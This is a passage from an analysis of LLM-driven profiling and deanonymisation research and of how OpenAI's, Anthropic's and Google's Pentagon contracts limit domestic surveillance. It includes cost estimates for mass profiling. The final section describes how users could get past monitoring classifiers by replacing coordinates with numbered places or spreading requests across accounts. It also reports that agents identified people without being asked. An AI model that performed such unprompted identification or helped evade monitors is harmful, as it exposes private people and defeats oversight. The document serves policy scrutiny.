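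Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, studied much longer records. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four AI agents to plan the search, collect posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. They ran it on 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced an average of 86 attributes per person, some about health or relationships. One user had wondered whether he would fit into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car, which hinted at his height. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences and agreed with nearly all of them, but they could judge only whether the posts supported an inference, not whether it was true.

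### Putting a name to an anonymous account

These inferences become more dangerous when an agency can attach them to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

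They also built a procedure for searching large numbers of accounts. A model summarises each account, software finds the accounts with the most similar summaries, and stronger models choose the most likely match and estimate their confidence in it. The researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. The procedure found the right account for 45% of the profiles, at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct.

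People who publicly link their accounts are not trying hard to hide, so these rates are probably too high for careful users. The amount of text also makes a large difference. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users using only the films they discussed. They matched 3% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

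Chatbot prompts are often too short to identify their writers reliably. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise its own users after a privacy service had removed their names. With everyday chatbot conversations, they recognised at most about 10% of known users, while wrongly matching 10% of people who were not in the company's records. In a group of about 30 programmers, however, they recognised 50–75%.

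An agent may also identify people without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) tested agents on constructed cases in which an anonymous record and a named one shared a few details. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the prompt asked only for ordinary analysis. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the problem but also made the agents worse at their task. An analyst may therefore obey a rule against asking for identification, request a neutral summary, and still get a name.

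### What it would cost to profile a million people

Suppose an agency already holds text records on one million people and wants a short profile of each. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each person has 1,000 records of 50 tokens, or 50,000 tokens in total. (A token is a piece of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.) This is close to the Reddit users in Du and colleagues' study, who had written about 36,000 words each, or roughly 48,000 tokens.
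- The model reads everything once and writes a profile of 1,000 tokens.
- The model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. These are round numbers for a mid-priced model, not any company's quoted price.
- A human analyst reads the same material, about 37,500 words, at 250 words a minute. This takes two and a half hours, and writing the profile takes another half hour.
- The analyst costs $50 an hour including overheads, and works 2,000 hours a year.

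| | Language model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | 5.5 cents | $150 |
| One million people | $55,000 | $150 million (1,500 analysts for a year) |
| The 8,000 protesters in the city square | $440 | $1.2 million (12 analysts for a year) |

On these assumptions the model is about 2,700 times cheaper. Published comparisons give smaller ratios, about 50 in Du and colleagues' study and about 100 in Staab and colleagues'. This is partly because Staab and colleagues valued human labour at only $20 an hour and AutoProfiler's agents go over the material repeatedly. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio. If the agency needed a better model or repeated passes and spent 50 times as much, it would pay $2.75 million, not much more than ICE's PenLink contract. Running a web-searching agent on everyone, at Lermen and colleagues' $1 to $4 each, would cost $1 million to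 $4 million.

The estimate leaves out the cost of buying the data, matching records from different sources and running the model on a secure network. Those costs could easily exceed the model's, but an agency using human readers would pay most of them too. The estimate also leaves out checking the results, which can be much more expensive.

### False alarms, and who is easy to find

Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence. The agency's model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which would be an impressive result. It finds 90 of the plotters but also flags 9,999 innocent people (1% of the other 999,900), so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If an analyst spent three hours checking each flag, the checks would cost about $1.5 million, or 27 times as much as the original search.

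High costs therefore still protect people if the agency has to check a flag before acting on it, but they offer little protection if it acts on the flag alone, for instance by putting all 10,000 names on a list for extra airport screening.

The results are very different for a common trait. Suppose the agency wants to list the supporters of a political party, who make up 30% of the same million people, and the model has the same error rates.

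| | 100 people planning violence | 300,000 party supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged (90%) | 90 | 270,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% of everyone else) | 9,999 | 7,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 97.5% |

At the same level of accuracy, mass analysis is poor at finding terrorists but good at sorting citizens by their politics. This weakens the usual security justification, and it means that false positives in the search for terrorists are only a partial reassurance about privacy.

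An agency could reduce false alarms by acting only on the model's most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method would still find about 9% of identifiable people, and 90% of its matches would be correct. This estimate looks fragile because it requires the method to wrongly match only about one in a million accounts that have no match, and the researchers tested it on about 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be several in 10,000, in which case nearly all the matches would be wrong.

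The data may also be too thin to support an accurate guess. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) asked a model to infer the traits of 891 Australian Facebook users from the ads they had seen. It correctly identified the party preference of about 42% of them, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options, and the income bracket of about 9%, hardly better than chance. The method was 223 times cheaper than using human annotators, so an agency could afford to produce a million inaccurate profiles, which could harm people if officials trusted them.

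### How much older software could already do

Sceptics can reasonably say that governments did not need language models for much of this. The NSA was tracing chains of phone contacts in the 2000s, and Locate X can track a phone to its owner's home without analysing any text. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even relatively simple machine-learning models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

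Ko and colleagues' experiment with Netflix data supports the sceptics where records are plentiful and neatly structured. It tested whether AI could find one person among 1,000 from a few of their film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly wrong. With eight ratings, a statistical method from 2008 succeeded 98% of the time, which left AI almost no room to improve. With two ratings, the old method succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude 4.5.

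The gap is much larger for free text. On the Hacker News task, where the language-model procedure found 45% of the accounts, an adapted version of the same 2008 method found 0.1%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which was designed for film ratings and had to work from a list of 332 attributes such as cities and programming languages. A competition to guess the sex of Twitter users offers a fairer comparison. The best specialised program reached 82% accuracy, and Staab and colleagues got 90% from GPT-4 on similar data. The specialised program needed 3,000 labelled examples to learn that one trait, whereas GPT-4 needed only a written question. An official who wanted to infer another trait could use GPT-4 again with a different question.

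In the protest example, older software could pick out the 8,000 phones and trace them to their owners' homes. But before AI, the agency would have needed a dozen analysts for a year to learn from years of posts what each owner believed and who their friends were, so it would probably have investigated only a few of the owners.

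## What surveillance does OpenAI's Pentagon contract forbid that the law allows?

A Pentagon unit could now afford to profile the 8,000 protesters in the city square, and the law might well let it buy the data. The contract wording that OpenAI has published would probably stop the unit from using OpenAI's models to build the profiles, because of two sentences that OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March 2026, three days after they reached their deal. The contract as first announced forbade hardly any surveillance that the law allows.

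### The published wording

OpenAI published an excerpt of the contract on 28 February and the two new sentences on 2 March. The full contract is still secret. These are the provisions that bear on surveillance:

- The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, its operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".
- When it handles "private information" for intelligence activities, it will comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 (the founding statute of the modern intelligence agencies), FISA, Executive Order 12333 and military directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose".
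- It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".
- It may not use the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit. That Act, from 1878, generally stops the military from enforcing civilian law without authority from Congress or the Constitution.
- Added on 2 March: "Consistent with applicable laws", including the first three authorities above, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to conduct domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals".
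- Added on 2 March: the Pentagon understands this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

OpenAI's red line is "mass domestic surveillance", but that phrase appears in none of these provisions. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that the contract made it explicit that such surveillance was not a lawful use, but the February excerpt does not, at least not in those words.

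These may not be the current terms. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the new sentences but had not signed them. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, which suggests that the agreement includes the addendum or something like it. But the latest OpenAI amendment that The Intercept describes dates from 27 February.

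In August, OpenAI's page still showed no later change. Defence officials had meanwhile announced contracts with seven companies, including OpenAI, to use their AI inside secure systems, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If OpenAI signed a new contract then, it has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the March sentences are still in the contract.

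### Are the military's intelligence agencies excluded?

OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman described a lesser requirement, a "follow-on modification" to the existing contract. Both statements are OpenAI's account of an assurance, and although its page quotes two new sentences that it presents as contract language, it quotes none that excludes the agencies.

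In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), two lawyers doubted the exclusion. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said he did not believe the provision was in the contract, since it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence analysis, such as analysis for the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, formerly of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract, not in a tweet. When OpenAI listed its contractual restrictions for The Intercept in September, it named the three red lines and did not mention the agencies.

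The exclusion matters if it is binding, because the NSA and DIA are the two Pentagon agencies best known for buying Americans' data. But it applies to agencies, not to all intelligence work. The February text regulates "intelligence activities", which would be unnecessary if the Pentagon planned none. Combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, have their own intelligence staffs, and the 27 February amendment lets OpenAI station engineers with them.

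The assurance may not cover US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations, because it is a combatant command. But Cyber Command works closely with the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both at once. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a separate $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and Cyber Command was active when OpenAI issued its March statement.

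OpenAI has also described the exclusion in terms of legal authority. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, reportedly told a colleague that the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs covert action and much intelligence gathering. Nolan explains that the DIA does some of its work under Title 10, which governs the armed forces. A ban on Title 50 work would not by itself stop a unit operating under Title 10 from analysing purchased data, and work under the two titles can look much the same.

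### The February text followed the law almost exactly

The word "unconstrained" removes most of the force of the original monitoring ban, because nearly every government programme has some constraint. A government lawyer could truthfully have called even the NSA's bulk collection of phone records constrained, since court orders limited how analysts searched them. The ban's final words, "as consistent with these authorities", weaken it further because they seem to exempt any monitoring that the listed laws allow.

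The other large gap was the term "private information." Nothing published defines it, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that information anyone can buy is not private. Axios pointed out that this would have let the Pentagon use purchased location, web browsing and financial data.

The reference to "a defined foreign intelligence purpose" adds no new limit, because the clause only commits the Pentagon to follow directives that already bind it. A unit that profiled protesters because they opposed a domestic policy would lack such a purpose, but the directives already require one. The exception for lawful policing also leaves existing legal limits unchanged. The qualifiers on the Pentagon's permission to use the system add little, because "operational requirements" are the Pentagon's own needs and the excerpt does not identify the "well-established" protocols.

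The anonymous critics in Astral Codex Ten were therefore right that nothing in the February text would stop the Pentagon from running purchased data through ChatGPT to give each citizen a loyalty score. OpenAI replied that existing law already restricts the Pentagon heavily and that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal. This reply works only if OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on what the law forbids, and they may not have. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan answered, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." As The Intercept noted, the Pentagon had been doing it for years and considered it lawful.

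Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, soon conceded that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable "legal surveillance", according to TechRadar. He said the update addressed this. Altman told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement.

### What the March sentences add

The new sentences forbid more than OpenAI's own red line in one respect, because they omit the word "mass". Under a ban on tracking any American, it doesn't matter whether 8,000 protesters count as a "mass".

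The second sentence also closes the gap for purchased data. It covers "use" as well as "procurement", so it applies to an analyst working with records that someone else bought. It also covers "identifiable" information as well as personal information, which defeats ICE's argument that location data is harmless if it carries advertising identifiers instead of names. The sentence states the limit as the Pentagon's own understanding, which would help OpenAI in a dispute because the Pentagon could hardly claim later that it had understood something else.

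The main doubt is whether the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to surveillance the law already forbids. The Intercept objects that the government claims to comply with the law in every surveillance programme it runs. A practical argument for the narrow reading is that military investigators sometimes monitor an American soldier suspected of spying, with a court's permission, and the Pentagon is unlikely to have meant to give that up.

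OpenAI could reply that the opening words only give the reason for the ban. The second sentence supports that reading. The Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy Americans' data, so if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, the reference to purchased data would have no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. They also tend to give specific terms more weight than general ones, which partly answers a concern Astral Codex Ten raises, that the later clauses might not override the opening grant of "all lawful purposes". On balance, OpenAI has the better argument about purchased data, but its case is weaker for surveillance under a court order.

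The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow the ban further. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveat about intention was "the get out of jail free card". The caveat has a fair purpose, since without it an analyst who came across an American's messages while searching a captured foreign phone might break the contract by accident. But the words also seem to excuse surveillance that is fully predictable. In some areas of law, people count as intending a result if they know their actions are practically certain to cause it. Surveillance law is more forgiving, since information about Americans can count as "incidental" even if the agency expected to get it. The first sentence cites surveillance statutes, so the Pentagon would have good grounds for using the more forgiving meaning. In its own summary of the addendum, OpenAI leaves out both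 words and promises simply that its tools will not conduct domestic surveillance of US persons.

It is also unclear which activities the contract forbids, because the government does not count searching data it already holds as "surveillance". The words "tracking" and "monitoring" probably make the ban more likely to cover such searches. As Laperruque notes, the laws cited in the contract do not generally define those words, so a court might give them their ordinary meaning. Checking someone's records every week is monitoring in the ordinary sense, wherever the records came from.

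Finally, the ban protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". "Nationals" adds very few people, mainly American Samoans, who are US nationals but not citizens. The ban doesn't cover foreign students, tourists or undocumented immigrants. If some of the protesters in the square were on student visas, the Pentagon could track them with purchased data without breaching either sentence.

### Five requests

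In each request below, a military unit outside the intelligence agencies wants to use OpenAI's model for something no statute forbids.

| Request | Reading that forbids it | Reading that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one named American through purchased location data | The unit is deliberately tracking a US person with commercially acquired data | The law permits it, and the ban applies only "consistent with applicable laws" |
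| Analyse a foreign data set known to contain Americans | The unit knows it will be monitoring Americans and goes ahead | The unit is looking for foreigners, so any monitoring of Americans is incidental |
| Give every resident of a US city a risk score | Rating people from their personal records is a way of monitoring them | A score is a single calculation and does not follow anyone |
| Search stored records for an American's name | The unit is deliberately using the records to watch that person | Any surveillance ended when the government acquired the records |
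| Run a task that the NSA has passed on | The NSA is using the service through another unit | The unit is the user, and the NSA only receives the answer |

The contract very probably forbids tracking a named American. If an officer asked the model to work out from a broker's records where an activist sleeps, the request would fit the second March sentence almost exactly. The Pentagon could allow it only by arguing that its own stated understanding has no effect. Getting the records free from another agency wouldn't help much, because purchased data is only one example of what the sentence covers.

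A request to analyze the foreign data set is the easiest to justify under the contract's text. In Laperruque's example, an analyst could ask the model to find suspicious patterns in the location data of all the Muslim prayer app's users, and the model would process the movements of every American among them. The Pentagon could say it was not deliberately tracking any of them. OpenAI could have asked for a requirement to filter out phones in the United States first, as the DIA did with the data it bought, but the published text contains none. The contract gives Americans real protection only if the model flags an American's phone and the analyst then decides to track it.

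Risk scores are harder to classify. Laperruque imagines the military running threat assessments before it deploys to an American city, and asks whether studying someone's location would count as tracking while giving them a social score would not. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would regard AI-written dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance", even if they drew on both federal and commercial databases. OpenAI's case would be strongest if the military used purchased data and updated the scores every week, and much weaker if it scored everyone once using the government's own files.

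OpenAI might also invoke its third red line, since it gives "social credit" systems as an example of the automated decisions it will not support. But the matching contract clause covers only high-stakes decisions that law or policy already requires a person to approve. A unit could have the model produce the scores and let an officer decide what to do about the people with the top scores.

Whether the contract forbids surveillance using stored records depends heavily on how the government got them. If it bought them, the word "use" clearly favors reading the contract as forbidding the surveillance. If it intercepted them while targeting a foreigner, as with Anna's email to the chemist in Istanbul, the sentence about purchased data does not help her. OpenAI would have to argue that searching for her name is "monitoring". That argument is reasonable if an analyst searches for her every week,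 but weak if the analyst does it once.

The wording of the exclusion is not public, so the published text does not show whether the NSA request would be allowed. Laperruque asks whether anything stops an intelligence agency from having another part of the Pentagon run tasks for it, and what happens in joint task forces that include its staff. The bans on surveillance would still apply to whoever typed the request, so tracking a named American for the NSA this way would breach them. The exclusion matters most for large foreign data sets that include Americans, because the other clauses offer little protection there and the NSA has more such data than an ordinary military unit.

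### How Anthropic's terms differed

According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company in autumn 2025 to drop its usage policy and allow "all lawful uses", and the company agreed except on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the policy that applied to Anthropic's military work had always prohibited both. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that US law permits domestic surveillance. Michael called Anthropic's restrictions "just not workable".

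The two men traded draft language for three months. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted the phrase "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said this was the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most, according to Techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, similarly reports that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under FISA, but would not allow them to be used to collect and analyze unclassified commercial bulk data on Americans.

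Anthropic was therefore more permissive than OpenAI about who could use its models, since OpenAI says it has kept the NSA out, but it was probably stricter about what those users could do. A ban on *analysing* bulk data would apply whatever the analyst intended, and whether or not a search counts as surveillance. Such a ban could have stopped the city's risk scores and the search through the prayer app's users, which are the requests that OpenAI's wording handles worst. This comparison is tentative because the rest of Anthropic's sentence is not public and may have contained qualifications.

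The Pentagon accepted limits on purchased data from OpenAI only days after rejecting Anthropic's. One possible explanation is that the word "deliberate" in OpenAI's terms left the Pentagon free to analyse bulk data that includes Americans, while Anthropic's phrase would not have. Another is that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic than to its wording. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded in August that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael read Anthropic's latest draft and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Both explanations could be true, and the second makes it risky to conclude from the Pentagon's acceptance alone that OpenAI's wording sets no real limit.

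### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limit on surveillance | Who controls the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | System "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
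| xAI | Any lawful use | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Reflection AI | Any lawful use | Not public | Not public |

Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified networks on 27 April, just after more than 580 of its employees signed a letter asking it to refuse, according to The Next Web. The contract's reported limit on surveillance is much weaker than OpenAI's because it is worded as "not intended for" and "should not". The first phrase describes the product without restricting the customer, and contract lawyers normally use the second for advice and "shall not" for prohibitions. The limit also keeps the word "mass", and press accounts do not mention any term on purchased data.

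Google also accepted that it has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", in wording quoted by TechRadar. Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticising the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description seems accurate for the surveillance wording that has become public. Under that wording, all five requests above would probably go ahead, and Google could do little more than remind the Pentagon of the system's intended use.

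Very little is known about xAI's terms. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes Google's language as similar to that in the xAI and OpenAI deals. That is true of the permission for lawful use, but the reported Google terms on surveillance and filters differ considerably from those OpenAI has published, so the comparison tells us little about xAI's. OpenAI's February amendment has a section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents it received, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, where one would most likely appear.

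OpenAI said in February that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Google signed eight weeks after the March addendum, apparently without the addendum's wording on purchased data. Either the Pentagon did not offer that wording, or Google did not insist on it.

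## Who decides what is lawful, and can the answer change during the contract?

A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" relies on rules outside the contract, and the president or the Pentagon can change some of those rules alone. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the law as it stood at signing, but the published wording gives that claim little support. OpenAI also says its control of the models lets it check that the Pentagon respects the limits. That claim is more plausible, but hardly any of the evidence for it is public.

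### Who can change the rules

"Lawful" can refer to the Constitution and statutes, executive orders (the president's written instructions to federal agencies), or the Pentagon's own directives. OpenAI's contract cites all three.

| Kind of rule | Example in the contract | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Fourth Amendment | The Supreme Court, by reading it differently, or Congress and the states, by amending it | Usually years |
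| Statute | FISA | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually months or years |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333 | The president | A day |
| Departmental directive | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | Days, if they are in a hurry |

Congress can change the law quickly too. In August 2007, the Protect America Act went from introduction to the president's signature in four days. It let the government intercept foreigners' communications inside the United States without individual court orders. But members of Congress had to vote on it in public, and they set it to expire after six months.

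A president can change an executive order without any vote, as George W. Bush did three times with Executive Order 12333. A president may not need to publish the change, either. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the Senate about a classified opinion he had read from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. According to the opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has "modified or waived" it. If the government still holds that view, the published text of Executive Order 12333 may not show which rules the Pentagon is following.

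The Pentagon's directives are easier still to change, since the people they restrict report to the people who write them. Its rules on US persons' data have slightly more protection, because the attorney general has to approve them, but the attorney general also works for the president. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, thought the February contract added only one thing to the Pentagon's duty to obey the law, which was a duty to follow its own policy. The Pentagon can change that policy "whenever it wants", he wrote, in a post quoted by Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*

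### Does the contract freeze the law at signing?

OpenAI says its contract addresses this worry by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". When someone on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon acts, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied that the company "intended it to mean" the law at signing.

Howard and Versweyveld, the founders of Virgil Law, argue that US courts would read the words to mean the law at the time of use, rather than the law at signing. In ordinary usage, a neighbour who promises to drive a borrowed car legally has to obey the speed limit on the day he drives, even if it has changed since he made the promise. Parties who want only the law in force on a given date to apply can say so in a "freezing clause". Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and they would be pointless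 if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing.

The closest precedent for "all lawful use" terms is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress withdrew the treatment in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all "applicable" statutes and regulations, which the Supreme Court read as a duty to obey new laws as they took effect, not as a guarantee that the rules would stay the same.

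Howard and Versweyveld probably go too far when they also doubt that a court would enforce an explicit freezing clause against the US government, on the ground that the government cannot bargain away its power to legislate. One of their cases concerns a couple named Mottley, who accepted free train travel for life from a railway in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court refused to make the railway honour the deal because the new law had made it illegal to do so. The fear about the Pentagon is that the law will become *looser*. A statute that merely permits more surveillance would not force the Pentagon to carry it out with OpenAI's model, so the Pentagon could keep a promise to abstain without restricting Congress. *Winstar* itself also gives OpenAI some support, since the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise to the banks.

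The government could therefore agree to stricter limits than a future law might set, but the published text does not clearly show that it did. The best evidence that the contract freezes the rules is its reference to Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, wrote in the trade publication Washington Technology that this gives the company's reading "limited support". She would want wording such as "as in effect on" a particular date. Howard and Versweyveld object that the sentence citing the directive only describes what it requires, without making it part of the contract.

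The contract's other references do less to fix the rules as of a particular date. It cites FISA with the year 1978, but the year is part of the statute's name. If the year froze the text, the contract would exclude Section 702, which Congress added thirty years later, and presumably neither side wants that. The contract gives no date for Executive Order 12333, the "applicable" directives on intelligence, or the "Department policy" that determines when a weapon needs human control.

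Mulligan's statement about what OpenAI intended would not settle the matter either, because courts generally enforce a meaning that both parties shared, but one party's private understanding does not bind the other. Alan Rozenshtein suggested on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI may have believed in good faith that the Pentagon's guidelines protected it, while the Pentagon was thinking "that's great for us 'cause we can change the guidelines".

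A freeze could also leave out improvements in the law. *Chatrie* was decided four months after OpenAI's deal, so on a literal version of Mulligan's reading, the contract would not include the case's rule on phone location. The Pentagon would still have to obey the ruling, but OpenAI could not treat a violation as a breach of contract.

This dispute matters less for the March sentence about purchased data, because that sentence describes the forbidden conduct directly. If Congress passed a law next year that expressly let the Pentagon buy Americans' location records, OpenAI could still point to the Pentagon's stated understanding that the contract prohibits deliberate tracking with such data. The Pentagon would reply that the ban applies only "consistent with applicable laws", and the new law would strengthen that reply.

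### A disagreement, followed to its end

Suppose that in 2027 a military headquarters buys the location records of the 8,000 protesters in the city square and asks OpenAI's model to profile them. The headquarters' lawyer has advised that the purchase is lawful and that studying the records is not surveillance. OpenAI finds out about the profiling and believes it breaks both the law and the contract.

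The lawyer's reading governs at the start, because the officers act on it. If OpenAI complains, the question may go up to the Pentagon's general counsel and then to the Office of Legal Counsel, whose memos had kept the bulk collection of phone records going. An executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025 makes the president's and attorney general's opinions on the law controlling for all executive branch employees. Everyone in this chain works for the customer. The government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", writes Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*

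OpenAI may not see the executive branch's reasoning for a legal interpretation it disagrees with. Laperruque points out that members of Congress have asked for years how the executive branch reconciles its data purchases with the Fourth Amendment and have not received a full public answer.

Whether OpenAI has to keep the service running during the dispute depends on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier normally has to "proceed diligently" with the work while the dispute continues, so that a disagreement over terms does not interrupt a mission (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). The supplier can then claim compensation under the Contract Disputes Act.

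OpenAI's agreement appears to be a different type, an "other transaction agreement", which is a flexible arrangement used mainly for research and prototypes. The Pentagon's award notice, reproduced by HigherGov, describes OpenAI's 2025 award this way, and The Intercept describes the February deal as the latest version of that award. Tillipman noted in March that OpenAI had not identified the type of agreement. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements, and the parties can write almost any disputes procedure. They could have copied the duty to keep working, or let OpenAI suspend the service as soon as it suspected a breach. OpenAI has not published which procedure they chose.

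A clause that merely repeats the law can still help OpenAI bring a lawsuit. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of the protesters' Fourth Amendment rights, Tillipman explains, but it could sue over a breach of its own contract. It would most likely be asking for money, because the federal court that hears most contract claims against the government has little power to order an agency to stop doing something. OpenAI's own loss would be hard to price, since the Pentagon had presumably paid its bills. The protesters, who suffered most of the harm, would probably have no rights under the contract.

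The Court of Federal Claims might not hear the case. *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, a law review article by McDowell, refers in its title to a "jurisdictional black hole" for disputes over how the parties carry out other transaction agreements. McDowell proposes requiring a clause that would give the court a firmer basis for awarding money.

Secrecy could also prevent a court from deciding the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract in 1991 after two companies failed to deliver a stealth aircraft. The companies argued that the government had withheld secret knowledge they needed to build it. The Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a valid defence of this kind, the court should leave both sides where they stood on the day they went to court. OpenAI might likewise be unable to prove what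 a classified unit had done with its model.

OpenAI's remaining option is to end the contract. It says it could do so over a breach, but the required notice is unknown, and so is whether the Pentagon would have time to fix the breach first. Ending the contract would not undo the profiles. OpenAI would also need to be fairly confident of its legal position, because if it cut off the headquarters and a tribunal later decided that the use was permitted, OpenAI would be the party in breach. Ambiguous wording therefore helps the Pentagon, which can go ahead while the question is open.

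The government might also refuse to let the supplier leave. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders depended so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier considering going public would have Anthropic's blacklisting in mind. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the appeals court's September decision rested on a broad reading of a supply chain statute and could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

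### Would OpenAI find out?

All of this assumed OpenAI learned about the profiling. A company can usually inspect its own logs on an ordinary commercial service. But people need a security clearance and a specific reason to see material on a classified network, and the customer decides who has both.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would probably miss | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
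| Classifiers | Requests whose text reveals a forbidden purpose, or thousands of similar requests | Facts outside the text, such as who a person is or how the unit got the data | OpenAI says it can run and update them |
| Cloud-only hosting | Copying the model onto a device that OpenAI cannot reach | Forbidden work done through the normal service | OpenAI has not said who holds the logs |
| Cleared staff | Misuse in projects they work on | Misuse anywhere else | The contract allows engineers in combatant commands; their number is unknown |
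| Audit and notice rights | Patterns in past use, or a new use the customer has to report | Anything the customer leaves out of the records | No such right appears in the published text |

Classifiers are the only one of these safeguards likely to stop a request before the model answers it. Their main weakness is that legality often depends on facts that do not appear in the request. An officer might upload a file of location points and ask where the phone's owner usually sleeps. The contract allows this if the owner is an insurgent in Syria, but very probably not if the owner is an activist in Ohio. Coordinates would distinguish these two cases, but a unit could replace them with numbered places, perhaps for ordinary security reasons. A filter strict enough to block every such request would also block a great deal of legitimate military intelligence work.

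A filter would be more likely to catch the whole protest job, because 8,000 nearly identical requests for personal profiles form an obvious pattern. The unit could spread the requests over several months and accounts, but that would take some effort and would look bad if it became public.

Nolan reported in March that OpenAI would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build", so these systems were at least partly unbuilt when OpenAI announced the deal. OpenAI has not published any test of how well they detect domestic surveillance.

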